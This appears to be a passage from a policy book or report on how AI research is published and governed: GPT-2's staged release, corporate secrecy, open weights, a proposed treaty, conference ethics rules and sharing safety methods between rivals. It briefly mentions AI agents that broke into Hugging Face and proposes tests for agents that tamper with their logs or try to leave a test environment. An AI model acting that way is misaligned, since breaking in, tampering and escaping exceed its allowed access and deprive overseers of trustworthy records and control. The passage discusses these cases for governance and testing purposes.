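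As a hypothetical example, suppose a state laboratory has a 95% chance of getting a published method to work and an 80% chance of discovering it without help. Publication raises its chance of having a working method by 15 percentage points. A lone amateur's chance might rise from 0% to 5%, and a competent criminal group's from 5% to 60%. Someone who considered only the state laboratory would conclude that publication made little difference. In a race, developers with plenty of computing power but few good ideas of their own are most like the criminal group.

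Defenders gain from publication only if they didn't already know about the threat, a good defence exists, and enough people adopt it. Nuclear research often fails the second condition, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter. AI research may fail the first condition for large technology companies, which defend many of the platforms that AI might attack, because their own AI researchers may find the important ideas without a publication.

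Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what choice they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the common argument that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If ten teams each publish a method because they expect one of the other nine to, it becomes public even if all ten think it should not.

This advice is less helpful to a researcher who knows that another team won't hold back, as Joliot-Curie believed in 1939. By withholding her paper, she would lose the credit and delay the method by perhaps a month. She could partly solve this problem by waiting until another group is ready to publish, but she would need some way of knowing when they were.

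### Why software flaws are a poor model

Much of the early debate about publishing AI research drew on ideas from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes the program, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. This works because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and updates reach many users automatically. Another reason to publish is that attackers might have found the flaw on their own.

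Many AI harms exploit people rather than programs. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. It may also be unclear whom to warn. The Partnership on AI points out that a convincing fake video exploits human eyesight, which no company is responsible for fixing.

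Shevlane and Dafoe compare these cases with physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. His rule of publishing flaws made sense for programs that update themselves, but much less for millions of locks in doors around the world.

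Software that detects AI output is often proposed as the equivalent of a patch, but attackers can use the detector too. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, along with a detector for its articles. When they discarded the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many new examples. A detector for fake voices would have a different problem, since it might have to monitor everybody's calls.

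The software practice of giving a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it works for some flaws in AI systems that run on a company's own servers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to extract part of a hidden model by sending it ordinary queries. They warned the affected companies and published after OpenAI and Google had changed their services. A developer that has released its weights can't fix the copies other people hold. A patch also can't help with racing, because it can't remove a rival's knowledge of a better training method.

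Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They left out most of the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion supports examining risky papers more closely, but not secrecy in general.

### GPT-2, the first large test

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs about almost anything. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said the company would not release the full model because it feared malicious uses, such as producing deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called this decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It also held back the training data and code, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

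OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest, with 124 million, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as model size increased. Four research organisations analysed the full model before its release, which was an early form of structured access.

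Outside research gave some support to OpenAI's worries about GPT-2. In August, OpenAI reported on a study by two Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the samples, so the test measured what a propagandist could do with the model rather than what the model did alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

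Detection was not good enough to help much. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1% of a million posts were machine-written. The detector would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

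The company released the full model anyway, partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. Readers rated its credibility at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every increase can look small even as the increases add up. To avoid this, it could compare each new model with the first one it released, or decide in advance at what score it would stop releasing models.

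OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, though it acknowledged it could not see every threat. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have helped, or the people who misused it may have kept quiet.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own versions of GPT-2. That month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, released a copy of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI did. Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University, argued that a delay protects nobody if a model is easy to copy. They showed that capable students could copy GPT-2, but most spammers lack those students' skills. Releasing the weights also helped people who could never have trained the model themselves.

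Other groups also withheld or delayed models. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the team behind Grover delayed the public release of its largest version by several months. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. But before OpenAI had finished its staged release, Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. The delay postponed public access to OpenAI's model but didn't stop competitors from building larger ones.

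Some critics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Few people would have heard of the model without the warnings. But publicity doesn't explain why the company paid for months of follow-up work and then gave the model away. OpenAI probably wanted the attention and was also worried about misuse.

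Others disagreed about the decision itself. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the education site fast.ai, set out a case for release because its author thought that side had received too little careful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people will use their models. Richard Socher of Salesforce first said such models were not dangerous, but when his team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish.

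Any protection from withholding GPT-2 would not have lasted. By May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024), a widely read AI blogger. Looking back on the episode that year, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, warned about using imagined future harms to justify policies today, because people are bad at predicting when harms will come and how severe they will be (reported in Willison, 2024).

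GPT-2 made it normal for a developer to ask whether to release a model at all, which few had discussed in public before. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its successor. It said that selling access through its own servers let it respond to misuse and paid for its research. From then on, withholding weights protected the public from some kinds of misuse as well as OpenAI's business from copying.

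### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

The dispute over GPT-2 also led the Partnership on AI to spend two years working on how AI research is published. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders and conferences. The last column gives a rough judgement of what happened afterwards.

| Recommendation | For whom | Uptake by 2026 |
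|---|---|---|
| Report a paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used | Researchers | Common at conferences, rare for frontier models |
| Make it normal to discuss consequences | Researchers | Partial |
| Review consequences earlier in a project | Research leaders | A few universities, while companies mostly test finished models |
| Commend researchers who identify possible harms | Research leaders | Little |
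| Add consequences to the criteria for peer review | Conferences and journals | Partial |
| Review risky papers separately | Conferences and journals | Some large conferences |

NeurIPS had started on some of these measures before the white paper appeared, with impact statements in 2020 and an author checklist in early 2021. The recommendations fit academic papers better than frontier models, because a conference can review only what authors submit and so can't check the work of a company that publishes nothing.

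The Partnership on AI also described how a cautious researcher can lose out. A competitor might launch a similar system while she works on safeguards, or a conference might reject her paper because she withheld the data. She might also lose credit for a discovery because she cannot register it without publishing it. A professional society could solve the last problem at little expense by keeping a confidential, dated record of results that researchers choose to delay. The committee that delayed American papers on fission in 1940 offered something similar.

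### Why companies publish less

In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training method, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

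Google DeepMind had published many of the ideas its rivals built on. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers needed more approvals before publishing. An employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked one paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and another on flaws in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

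An embargo on training methods might slow the race a little, but embargoing evidence that a model is unsafe does nothing for safety. Publishing that evidence would give rivals no new capability, and withholding it keeps customers and other researchers from learning about a danger.

Companies guard efficient training methods because they are valuable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If only one company had a year's worth of improvements, it could train a $900 million model for $300 million, or spend the full $900 million on a much better one. By this estimate, the transformer, the design behind most language models, was worth about two years of progress. Google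 researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI based GPT-2 on it.

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's 2026 report because it could speed up other developers, and competitors would probably have valued it highly for the same reason.

Secrecy probably hinders outside safety researchers more than rival companies. A rival can hire someone who knows the method, which is easier in California because the state doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, but a university researcher who wants to study how a training method affects a model's honesty can't do the same. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers preferred employers that let them publish, because papers helped their careers. This gave companies a reason to keep publishing, but high pay and valuable shares seem to have weakened it.

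Secrecy also increases suspicion, because claims such as Altman's 2017 warning about a secret Chinese AGI project are hard to refute when nobody can see what a rival is doing. A company could reduce this suspicion without revealing its methods by saying roughly how capable its unreleased models are and what precautions it is taking. It is safer to publish the precautions first, since news about capability can intensify a close race.

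### The argument for open weights

Some developers argue that secrecy is dangerous. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its main argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and that, if a few companies control the best models, a failure at one affects everybody. According to the letter, open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models.

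Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later it said it had never called for a ban on open weights, but warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than America's and that criminals could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It asked for action against industrial-scale distillation.

Each side stands to gain if people accept its argument. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run independently. OpenAI signed the letter while keeping its most capable models closed. These interests are a reason to judge each argument on its merits rather than by who supports it, though they don't make either argument wrong.

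Open weights help safety research because a researcher who has them can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer objects. But other people can use the weights to remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. When nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, its weights are therefore a worse choice for a first release than code or papers.

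The effect on the race is harder to judge. Free models reduce what a closed developer can earn from a small lead, so developers might have less reason to race for one. Closed developers might also have less money for safety. A reasonable compromise would be to release weights only when a model is well behind the frontier and has passed tests for serious misuse. Safety researchers could then study the model freely, and the leading developers would learn little from it.

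### A treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, would go much further. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². It would also prohibit some research on more efficient training methods and on alternatives to today's approach, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

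They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computation would fail unless research is restricted too. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring its training. A breakthrough like the transformer could shorten that time without warning, and a completely different approach might need little computation from the start.

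Governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They propose exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

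The arithmetic is a strong argument that a limit on computation can't last by itself. Enforcing limits on research would be much harder. Some work is both safety research and capabilities research, so officials would have to decide which experiments to allow in a field where experts disagree. Automated AI research would also make inspections less effective, because a few people with many AI agents could do work that once needed a large team, leaving inspectors fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement.

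### How to tell caution from commercial secrecy

The Partnership on AI warned that a company might adopt a very restrictive publication policy and call it responsible when its real aim was to protect intellectual property. An outsider can't read a company's motives, but she can ask questions whose answers would differ depending on the motive:

1. Did the company say in advance what would lead it to publish, and did it keep its word?
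2. Does it publish safety findings that embarrass it?
3. Does it limit the dangerous capability itself, or does it withhold the method while selling the capability to almost anyone?
4. Have independent experts seen what it withheld, and are they free to say whether they accept its reasons?
5. Does it withhold dangerous papers that have no commercial value as readily as harmless papers that rivals would want?

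Answering the last question requires a record of what the company has withheld. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended keeping a record of papers rejected because of their risk, and suggested that outside experts could help judge which risks were acceptable. Companies could give similar experts a confidential list of the work they hold back. Suppose that, among a company's published and withheld papers, the experts find 20 that are dangerous but commercially worthless and 20 that are harmless but valuable to rivals. If the company withheld 15 of the dangerous papers and three of the valuable ones, safety explains its choices fairly well. If those numbers were reversed, competition explains them better. Papers that are both dangerous and valuable don't help settle the question.

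OpenAI did well on most of these tests with GPT-2. It explained its plan, gave outside researchers access, published results that supported both its critics and itself, and eventually released the model. Its GPT-4 report does badly on the first test because it set no condition for publishing the missing details. DeepMind's reported embargo has a fixed length, which counts in its favour, but the account of a blocked paper about Gemini would count heavily against it if true. Anthropic let METR see its evidence and say how much was redacted, though readers still can't judge the redactions.

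The tests work best when a company says it is withholding research to prevent misuse. If it says instead that publishing would speed up its rivals, safety and commercial motives both lead it to withhold the same papers, so outsiders can judge its motive only by what it does with the time it gains. A developer that keeps its methods secret and still launches each model as soon as it can is using secrecy to win the race. One that wants to slow the race should be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model.

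## Conference rules and professional codes

Most researchers and companies decide for themselves what to withhold, but conferences and professional societies can set rules for many of them at once. A code is a written statement of how members of a profession or organisation should behave. Members who break it usually face disapproval, or at worst expulsion. A submission rule is a condition that a paper must meet before a conference will consider it, and organisers can reject a paper unread if it doesn't comply. In a review, experts judge a single piece of work, and whoever runs the review can refuse to publish or fund it. All these sanctions work only on people who want the membership, publication or money that the institution offers.

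### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Under the race-avoidance principle, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". The signatories include Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who now lead frontier developers.

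In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) interviewed several researchers about the principle, and those who agreed with it understood it in different ways. The philosopher Patrick Lin saw it as a matter of research culture, and thought the field had to build that culture first because its members came from so many disciplines. John Havens of the IEEE thought companies that took their time over safety standards would make better and more trusted products. The psychologist Joshua Greene considered cutting corners selfish, since it puts everyone at risk for private gain.

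Greene's explanation doesn't fit developers who race because they distrust their rivals, and an appeal to their conscience could make them race harder. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, told Conn that the principle would also be difficult to police, except by people accepting it.

The principle doesn't define corner-cutting or specify who should check companies for it. Nobody could use it to settle, for example, whether OpenAI cut corners when it reportedly gave its testers less time.

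### The ACM code and the IEEE standards

The ACM revised its code of ethics in 2018, for the first time since 1992. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm and report signs of danger, and may need to report them outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing. They should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. This condition fits frontier models well, but a company could probably meet it by retesting its model after launch. The ACM can expel members who break the code.

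The IEEE's code similarly requires members to put public safety first and to disclose dangers promptly. A post on the blog of Stanford's AI laboratory, SAIL, recommended both codes to AI researchers, though it noted that many of their principles are common sense and that general codes may miss problems specific to AI.

The IEEE also publishes technical standards. IEEE 7000 describes how engineers can find out what matters to the people a system will affect and turn this into design requirements. IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency, and IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design. Outsiders can check whether a product meets a standard much more easily than they can check whether a company has cooperated enough. But companies can ignore these standards unless a law or a customer requires them, and a company in a hurry has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

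### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

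All participants then read 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office, and 84% of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. By the published counts, 43% of professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not. The researchers found that seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations.

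The experiment could have missed a real effect of codes. With groups of about 50 professionals, it would reliably have detected only large differences, of very roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to a general reminder. No manager was pressing the participants to do something wrong, and a code may help most under that kind of pressure. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others found no effect.

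News may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more careful. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might choose better if they could see how their decisions resemble well-known cases. This would be easy to try in a course that asks AI researchers what they would have done in the week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a later experiment could test whether the course changed their choices.

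### Professions that can end a career

Medicine and engineering also have codes, but they have bodies that can stop people from practising. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research had linked a childhood vaccine to autism. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design.

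These penalties work because the law reserves certain tasks for licensed people. If only a licensed engineer can approve building plans, a developer can't hire just anyone to approve unsafe ones. An engineer who refuses also knows that her replacement would risk the same penalty, which greatly weakens the argument that someone less careful will take her place.

Computing has mostly rejected licensing. In 1999 the ACM opposed it for software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few engineers needed a licence, since companies could legally employ anyone to write their software.

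A law could require a licensed person to approve a frontier model before its release. In the launch-week example, a manager whose safety researcher refused to sign could not ask an unqualified colleague to sign instead. But a licensing board would need to know what a competent person would have done, and AI researchers cannot calculate whether a model will tamper with its logs the way structural engineers can calculate how much weight a walkway must bear. Most people qualified to sit on such a board also work for the companies it would judge, or may want to. Licensing might therefore begin with narrower checks that people already know how to do, such as confirming that a test environment is cut off from the internet.

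### The broader impact statement

Conferences can reject papers, though they can't end a researcher's career. In 2018 a group of 46 academics and other researchers proposed that computing papers explain a technology's possible harms as well as its benefits. NeurIPS adopted a similar rule in 2020, requiring every submission to include a short statement on the work's broader impact.

Many authors disliked the rule. Partnership on AI's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), a report on a workshop for conference organisers, describes confusion, scepticism and even hostility. Deborah Raji, who helped run ethics review at NeurIPS in 2021, told the workshop that many researchers saw their work as something they handed off to engineers, who were then responsible for how people used it. She pointed out that this view no longer fit a field where companies did or funded so much of the research.

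The statements were uneven. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample from 2020 and found that authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment in varying detail and with varying certainty. Margarita Boyarskaya and her co-authors identified recurring weaknesses: authors overlooked some of the people their work might affect, blamed harm on whoever supplied the data, treated technical progress as a benefit in itself, or confidently claimed that their work could do no harm. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand statements and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance, and that the process should be more transparent.

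Authors had little reason to write more, because a frank description of a danger might worry a reviewer and a vague one carried no penalty. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, but this rarely determined whether it was accepted. In 2020 the organisers sent about a dozen papers to ethics reviewers and rejected a handful. In 2021 reviewers flagged 300 of roughly 9,100 submissions, or about 3%, according to the Partnership on AI report.

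For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. This made social impact one of several routine questions, which probably reduced the resentment. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought a checklist could get authors to start thinking about ethics but might miss harms that nobody had listed. They recommended combining checklists with open-ended statements.

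### What NeurIPS and ICML require in 2026

Authors who submit to NeurIPS must still complete the checklist, though they don't need a section on broader impacts. The handbook that NeurIPS (2026) published in April includes a code of ethics, under which authors should consider whether people could use their work to injure or kill, and should release easily misused models only with safeguards. The conference doesn't accept research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. In the handbook, NeurIPS also announced that authors would report how much computing power they had used, though part of this was optional and none of it would affect the reviews.

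NeurIPS ethics reviewers advise on up to five papers each and suggest ways to reduce harm (NeurIPS, 2026). They can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

ICML has kept the impact statement. BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?* reports that the statement doesn't count towards the eight-page limit. Recent ICML templates have offered a ready-made sentence for authors who think no consequence needs highlighting, and an author can comply by copying it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also requires accepted papers to summarise relevant conflicts of interest and sources of funding.

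Both conferences are stricter about other matters, as their rules on penalties show.

| Problem | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Wrong format or missing anonymity at ICML | Automatic rejection |
| Plagiarism or collusion at NeurIPS | Rejection of all the authors' papers, a report to their institutions and sanctions at later conferences |
| Grossly negligent reviewing at NeurIPS | Possible rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
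| Answering "no" on the NeurIPS checklist | Usually nothing |
| Gross breach of the NeurIPS code of ethics | Rejection in rare cases, in the past with guidance and an invitation to resubmit |

Conference organisers have good reason to be lenient about ethics. They can prove that an author copied a paragraph but can only guess whether a training method will do harm in five years. If they punished authors for admitting possible harms, authors would admit fewer. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being frank about a paper's limitations and possible harms.

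Some conferences give ethics more weight. Under the guidance for FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, reviewers base their ethical concerns on the ACM code, and the programme chairs then consider whether a paper is ethically sound just as they consider whether its methods are sound (FAccT, 2026). The ACM code can therefore help decide whether a paper is published, even though it had no measurable effect on developers in an experiment. Conferences also copy each other's rules. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021.

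None of the areas of concern in the NeurIPS code covers racing. Authors must consider whether their method could help a fraudster, but not whether it will mainly help developers build more capable models sooner. A conference could add a question about this, but many authors would not know the answer. It would be easier to require particular tests, such as checking whether an agent tampers with its logs or tries to leave its test environment.

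### Review before the money arrives

By the time a conference reviews a paper, its authors have finished the research and may have posted it online. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review starts earlier, when researchers apply for funding. Applicants to participating grant programmes describe how their project might harm society and how they will reduce the risk. A panel of faculty from several disciplines discusses this with them, and they receive no money until they have completed the process.

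Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues evaluated the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which covered a large AI grant programme. All survey respondents were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project, though the survey was small (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). Respondents judged the effect on their own work, so the result doesn't show that the projects became safer. But it compares well with the NeurIPS statements, which authors could write after making all the important decisions. The review panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse and unrepresentative data.

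Like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the review works because researchers need the grants. Frontier developers don't need them, so the review doesn't constrain them. Governments and cloud companies that give researchers free computing power could also require a review before large experiments, but this would mainly affect universities and start-ups.

### Do the rules reach the companies that race?

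The most serious objection to conference rules is that they bind the people who race least. A doctoral student needs accepted papers, so she fills in the checklist, but OpenAI released GPT-4 with its own technical report and needed no reviewer's approval. If a conference made its rules much stricter, companies could submit fewer papers, and the public would learn even less about their work.

DeepSeek's R1 is a partial exception. The company published a peer-reviewed paper on the model in *Nature* in September 2025 and added details about its training data and safety after reviewers asked for them. But it had released the model eight months earlier, so the review could not have delayed the launch.

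Frontier developers recruit many of their researchers from the people who publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so students may bring habits they learn there into companies. A newly qualified engineer, for example, expects to test a design before approving it. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop recommended ethics training based on exercises rather than lectures. Such training would take years to affect a company's decisions, and the new recruits would have much less say than the managers who set the launch date.

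Awards could work faster. The workshop suggested prizes and keynote talks for papers that handle ethical questions well. A prize for the best safety test would give company researchers an argument for publishing work that their employers might otherwise keep private. In 2026, NeurIPS also accepts papers on negative results as a separate type of contribution. If one company publishes the finding that a safety method failed, its rivals don't have to spend months trying it, which makes safety work less expensive for all of them.

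Sponsorship gives organisers more direct influence, because companies pay for stands where they can meet recruits. In 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed the leaders of its ethical AI team. A conference could accept money only from developers that publish serious incidents within, say, 60 days. Anthropic would have failed this condition in 2026, because one of its incidents came to light eight months after it happened. If only one conference set the condition, companies could recruit at the others, but they would find it much harder to avoid NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together. However, organisers need the money, and in its report the Partnership on AI expected sponsors to help pay for the ethics training.

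Workshops have lower stakes and fewer formalities. Organisers can bring together researchers from rival companies to agree on how to test for a particular danger without asking any company to reveal how it trains its models. Companies then find it harder to dismiss the test, because their own researchers helped design it.

The 2022 workshop also proposed slowing academic publishing through rolling deadlines and a chance to revise and resubmit papers. This could relieve pressure on students to rush out small results. It would do little to slow frontier developers, which can post their results whenever they like.

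### Learned societies in 2026

Forty-two mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, on 16 September 2026. All were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Society. According to Times Higher Education, they called the pace of AI development an emergency and asked the Society to use its influence to convey this to the government and the media. Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day.

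The signatories began their main argument with what mathematicians can judge for themselves, writing that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of top mathematicians in many parts of the subject. Eight days before the letter, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. The signatories thought it highly likely that AI was similarly strong in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and improving as fast.

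The signatories' evidence about mathematics is strong, but its implications for other fields are less certain. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can train a model on many problems without having a person mark each answer. Hacking is similar because an attack either works or fails, and the break-ins of 2026 support the signatories' concern. Designing a biological weapon, however, may also require slow laboratory work that no computer can check.

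The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies, which made them harder to dismiss. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presents the letter as an answer to people who think the warnings are hype from companies protecting their interests. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The same condition would exclude many leading AI researchers. Societies such as the ACM, AAAI and IEEE have more members who know how companies build AI models, but also more who work for those companies or hope to.

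The Royal Society does not appear to have replied publicly. It had already joined three other British academies in a statement after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The *UK national academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, reproduced by the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for systems to address both immediate harms and longer-term concerns about existential risk. Declaring an emergency would go much further, and the Society would have to speak for Fellows in many fields who may disagree.

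Other mathematical bodies had been more worried about exaggeration. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, covers the use of AI in mathematical research. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes the declaration's warning that developers have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and release results "on market timelines". In August the European Mathematical Society's executive committee acknowledged that mathematicians, including its own members, held a wide range of views on the declaration (EMS, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026).

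The June declaration and the September letter are compatible, since a company can exaggerate a product that is improving dangerously fast. In both cases, outsiders need to be able to check what the company has done. Semana's *Matemáticos de élite lanzan preocupante alerta sobre la IA* reports that, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society expressed urgent concern that OpenAI had used an internal model the public could not examine. A mathematical society has some influence here, because a company that wants credit for a famous proof needs mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians could ask for details of how the model worked before they celebrate the result.

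The Royal Society is also connected to the race through two of its Fellows, Hassabis and Musk. *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (2025), published on Occam's Typewriter, gathered 3,494 signatures and accused Musk of breaking the Society's code of conduct. The letter cited the Trump administration's treatment of American science, in which Musk played a leading role. The Society resisted calls to expel him. It would probably be even more reluctant to discipline a Fellow for releasing a model too soon, since scientists disagree about how much testing is enough.

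## Sharing safety research between rivals

Conference rules barely bind frontier developers, which can launch a model without publishing a paper. But companies will often voluntarily adopt a published safety method if it saves them time. Researchers can therefore try to make precautions take less time and money, and share them with every competitor. The benefit is smaller if companies respond by taking risks elsewhere, or if the method also makes models more capable.

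### What safety costs

Some researchers use the term "safety tax" for the speed or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. In the launch-week example, the company launched because a three-week repair would have cost it $200 million, while the expected loss from the fault was $40 million. Suppose another laboratory had published a tested repair that takes three days. If the company loses customers in proportion to the delay, waiting would cost it about $29 million, so it would wait even if its rival launched on time and nobody had promised anything. The same is true for any repair that takes four days or less.

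The main attraction of sharing safety research is that a company benefits from adopting a cheaper fix for a safety problem whatever its rivals do. A moratorium, by contrast, requires rivals to trust each other.

A company that develops and publishes a safety fix pays for all the research, while its rivals get the result for free. It may want to publish anyway, because an accident at a rival could lead to new laws and scare customers away from the whole industry. It will be less willing to share a method that customers pay for, such as one that makes agents more reliable. Universities and non-profits have no frontier models to sell, so they could do some of this work if companies gave them access to models worth studying.

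Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, also want researchers to reduce the performance lost to safety features. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they argue that this work should start early, because adding safety features late in development is more expensive and sometimes impossible. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Methods should also be ready before a crisis, since leaders in a crisis choose from the ideas already available. OpenAI resumed training within weeks of its September 2026 incident, and although a developer can install a known safeguard in that time, it can rarely invent a new one.

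### Risk compensation

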